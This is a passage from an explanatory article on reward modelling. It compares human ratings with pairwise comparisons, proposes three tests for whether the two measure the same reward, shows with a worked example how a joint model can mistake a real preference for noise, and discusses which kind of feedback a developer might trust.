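| Group | Average 3.7, median 4 | Average 3.0, median 3 | B, by 2 to 1 |

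The group's ratings favour A and its choices favour B, although each person's ratings agree with their choices. The results differ because the average rating reflects how strongly the third person feels, while the vote counts only which option each person prefers. Only data from people who do both tasks can distinguish this kind of disagreement from an effect of the response mode. They should do the tasks some time apart so that they don't repeat their earlier answers.

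### Three tests

A developer can start by training one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, then testing how well each predicts comparisons of answers that neither has seen. The ratings model may do worse just because ratings are noisier, so the developer should repeat the test with more ratings, since noise in the training data matters less as the data grow. If the ratings model levels off at a lower accuracy than the comparison model, ratings and comparisons probably measure different rewards. Ratings alone did about as well as comparisons in the HelpSteer2 results and closely matched them in the compressed-video results, which is some evidence for a shared reward.

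A second test gives the network two outputs, a rating reward and a comparison reward, and estimates the correlation ρ between them. The shared-reward assumption corresponds to ρ = 1. Comparisons don't determine each prompt's overall reward level, so ρ has to be defined on the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. The developer then checks whether the model with two rewards predicts held-out judgements better than the model with one. The test requires several ratings for at least some answers, because with only one rating per answer, a quirk in how people rate a particular answer can't be distinguished from random error.

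The third test names the suspected features. Write z(x) for a feature of answer x, such as its length, and let the rating reward be

r_rating(x) = r(x) + δ z(x)

where comparisons still depend on r alone. If δ is zero, the feature counts equally in both modes. Suppose a short answer leads a long one by 1 unit in comparisons, the long answer is 2 units longer, and δ is 0.7. The rating gap is then 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, and the order reverses. This test needs far less data than estimating a second reward, because thousands of answers share each feature. It can miss a difference that depends on a feature nobody thought to measure. It also can't detect an effect of the prompt's topic, which is the same for both answers and cancels in a comparison.

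### How a joint model can hide the problem

A joint model fitted to two different rewards may not look wrong. Suppose the rating reward and the comparison reward are normally distributed across answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and have a correlation of 0.5. The rating noise is also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and there are enough comparisons to determine the model's reward r almost entirely.

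The rating reward then equals 0.5r plus a remainder with a variance of 0.75 that cannot be predicted from r. The model treats this remainder as noise, so the noise standard deviation rises to √(1 + 0.75) = 1.32. The model also assumes that ratings depend on r rather than 0.5r, so fitting it doubles everything else in the formula.

| Quantity | True value | Joint model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of rating noise | 1 | 2.65 |
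| Cutpoints | −2, −0.5, 0.8, 2.2 | −4, −1, 1.6, 4.4 |
| Correlation between two ratings of one answer, before rounding to categories | 0.50 | 0.13 |

With these estimates, the model predicts the share of each rating exactly at any given r. A developer who sees only one rating per answer would conclude that ratings are very noisy and that people seldom use the ends of the scale. The last row of the table shows the error. If two people's ratings of the same answer agree much more than the fitted noise allows, the "noise" contains something that raters share. Loomes and Pogrebna found the same pattern, with high consistency within a task and low consistency between tasks.

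A large noise scale for ratings may therefore mean either that people rate carelessly or that they rate carefully by a standard the comparisons don't reflect. In the second case, the joint model gives the ratings little weight and treats a real preference as error.

When neither kind of feedback dominates, the learned reward is a compromise that depends on how much of each the developer collected. If annotators favour long answers when rating and short ones when comparing, collecting another 100,000 comparisons would shift the reward towards shorter answers, even though the annotators' opinions hadn't changed.

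### Which mode should a developer trust?

If the tests show two rewards, more data will not reveal which is right. Loomes and Pogrebna say they are agnostic about which task shows people's "true" preferences, although they use choices as their reference point. The developer has to decide what the reward is for, which is a value judgement as well as a statistical one.

A developer choosing between ratings and comparisons can reasonably consider how people will see the answers. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, as raters do, while someone choosing among several drafts compares them, as an annotator would. But people may miss an error in a single answer that they would care about if a second answer exposed it. A developer might therefore trust comparisons for medical advice, even though patients will never see two answers side by side.

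A developer can also use each kind of feedback for the part of the reward it measures best. Ratings could determine the average reward of each prompt's answers, while comparisons alone determine the differences in reward between those answers. This avoids the conflict over how to order the answers, but it still assumes that ratings follow the same standard across prompts.

Developers can also ask annotators to resolve their own conflicts. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 people who had reversed their preferences while playing for real money. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after hearing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their winnings. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected how they felt. The interviewers pressed harder each time someone held out, so some people may have changed their answers more to comply than because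 they had reconsidered. Developers who try this should keep the original answers and let annotators say that both were right.
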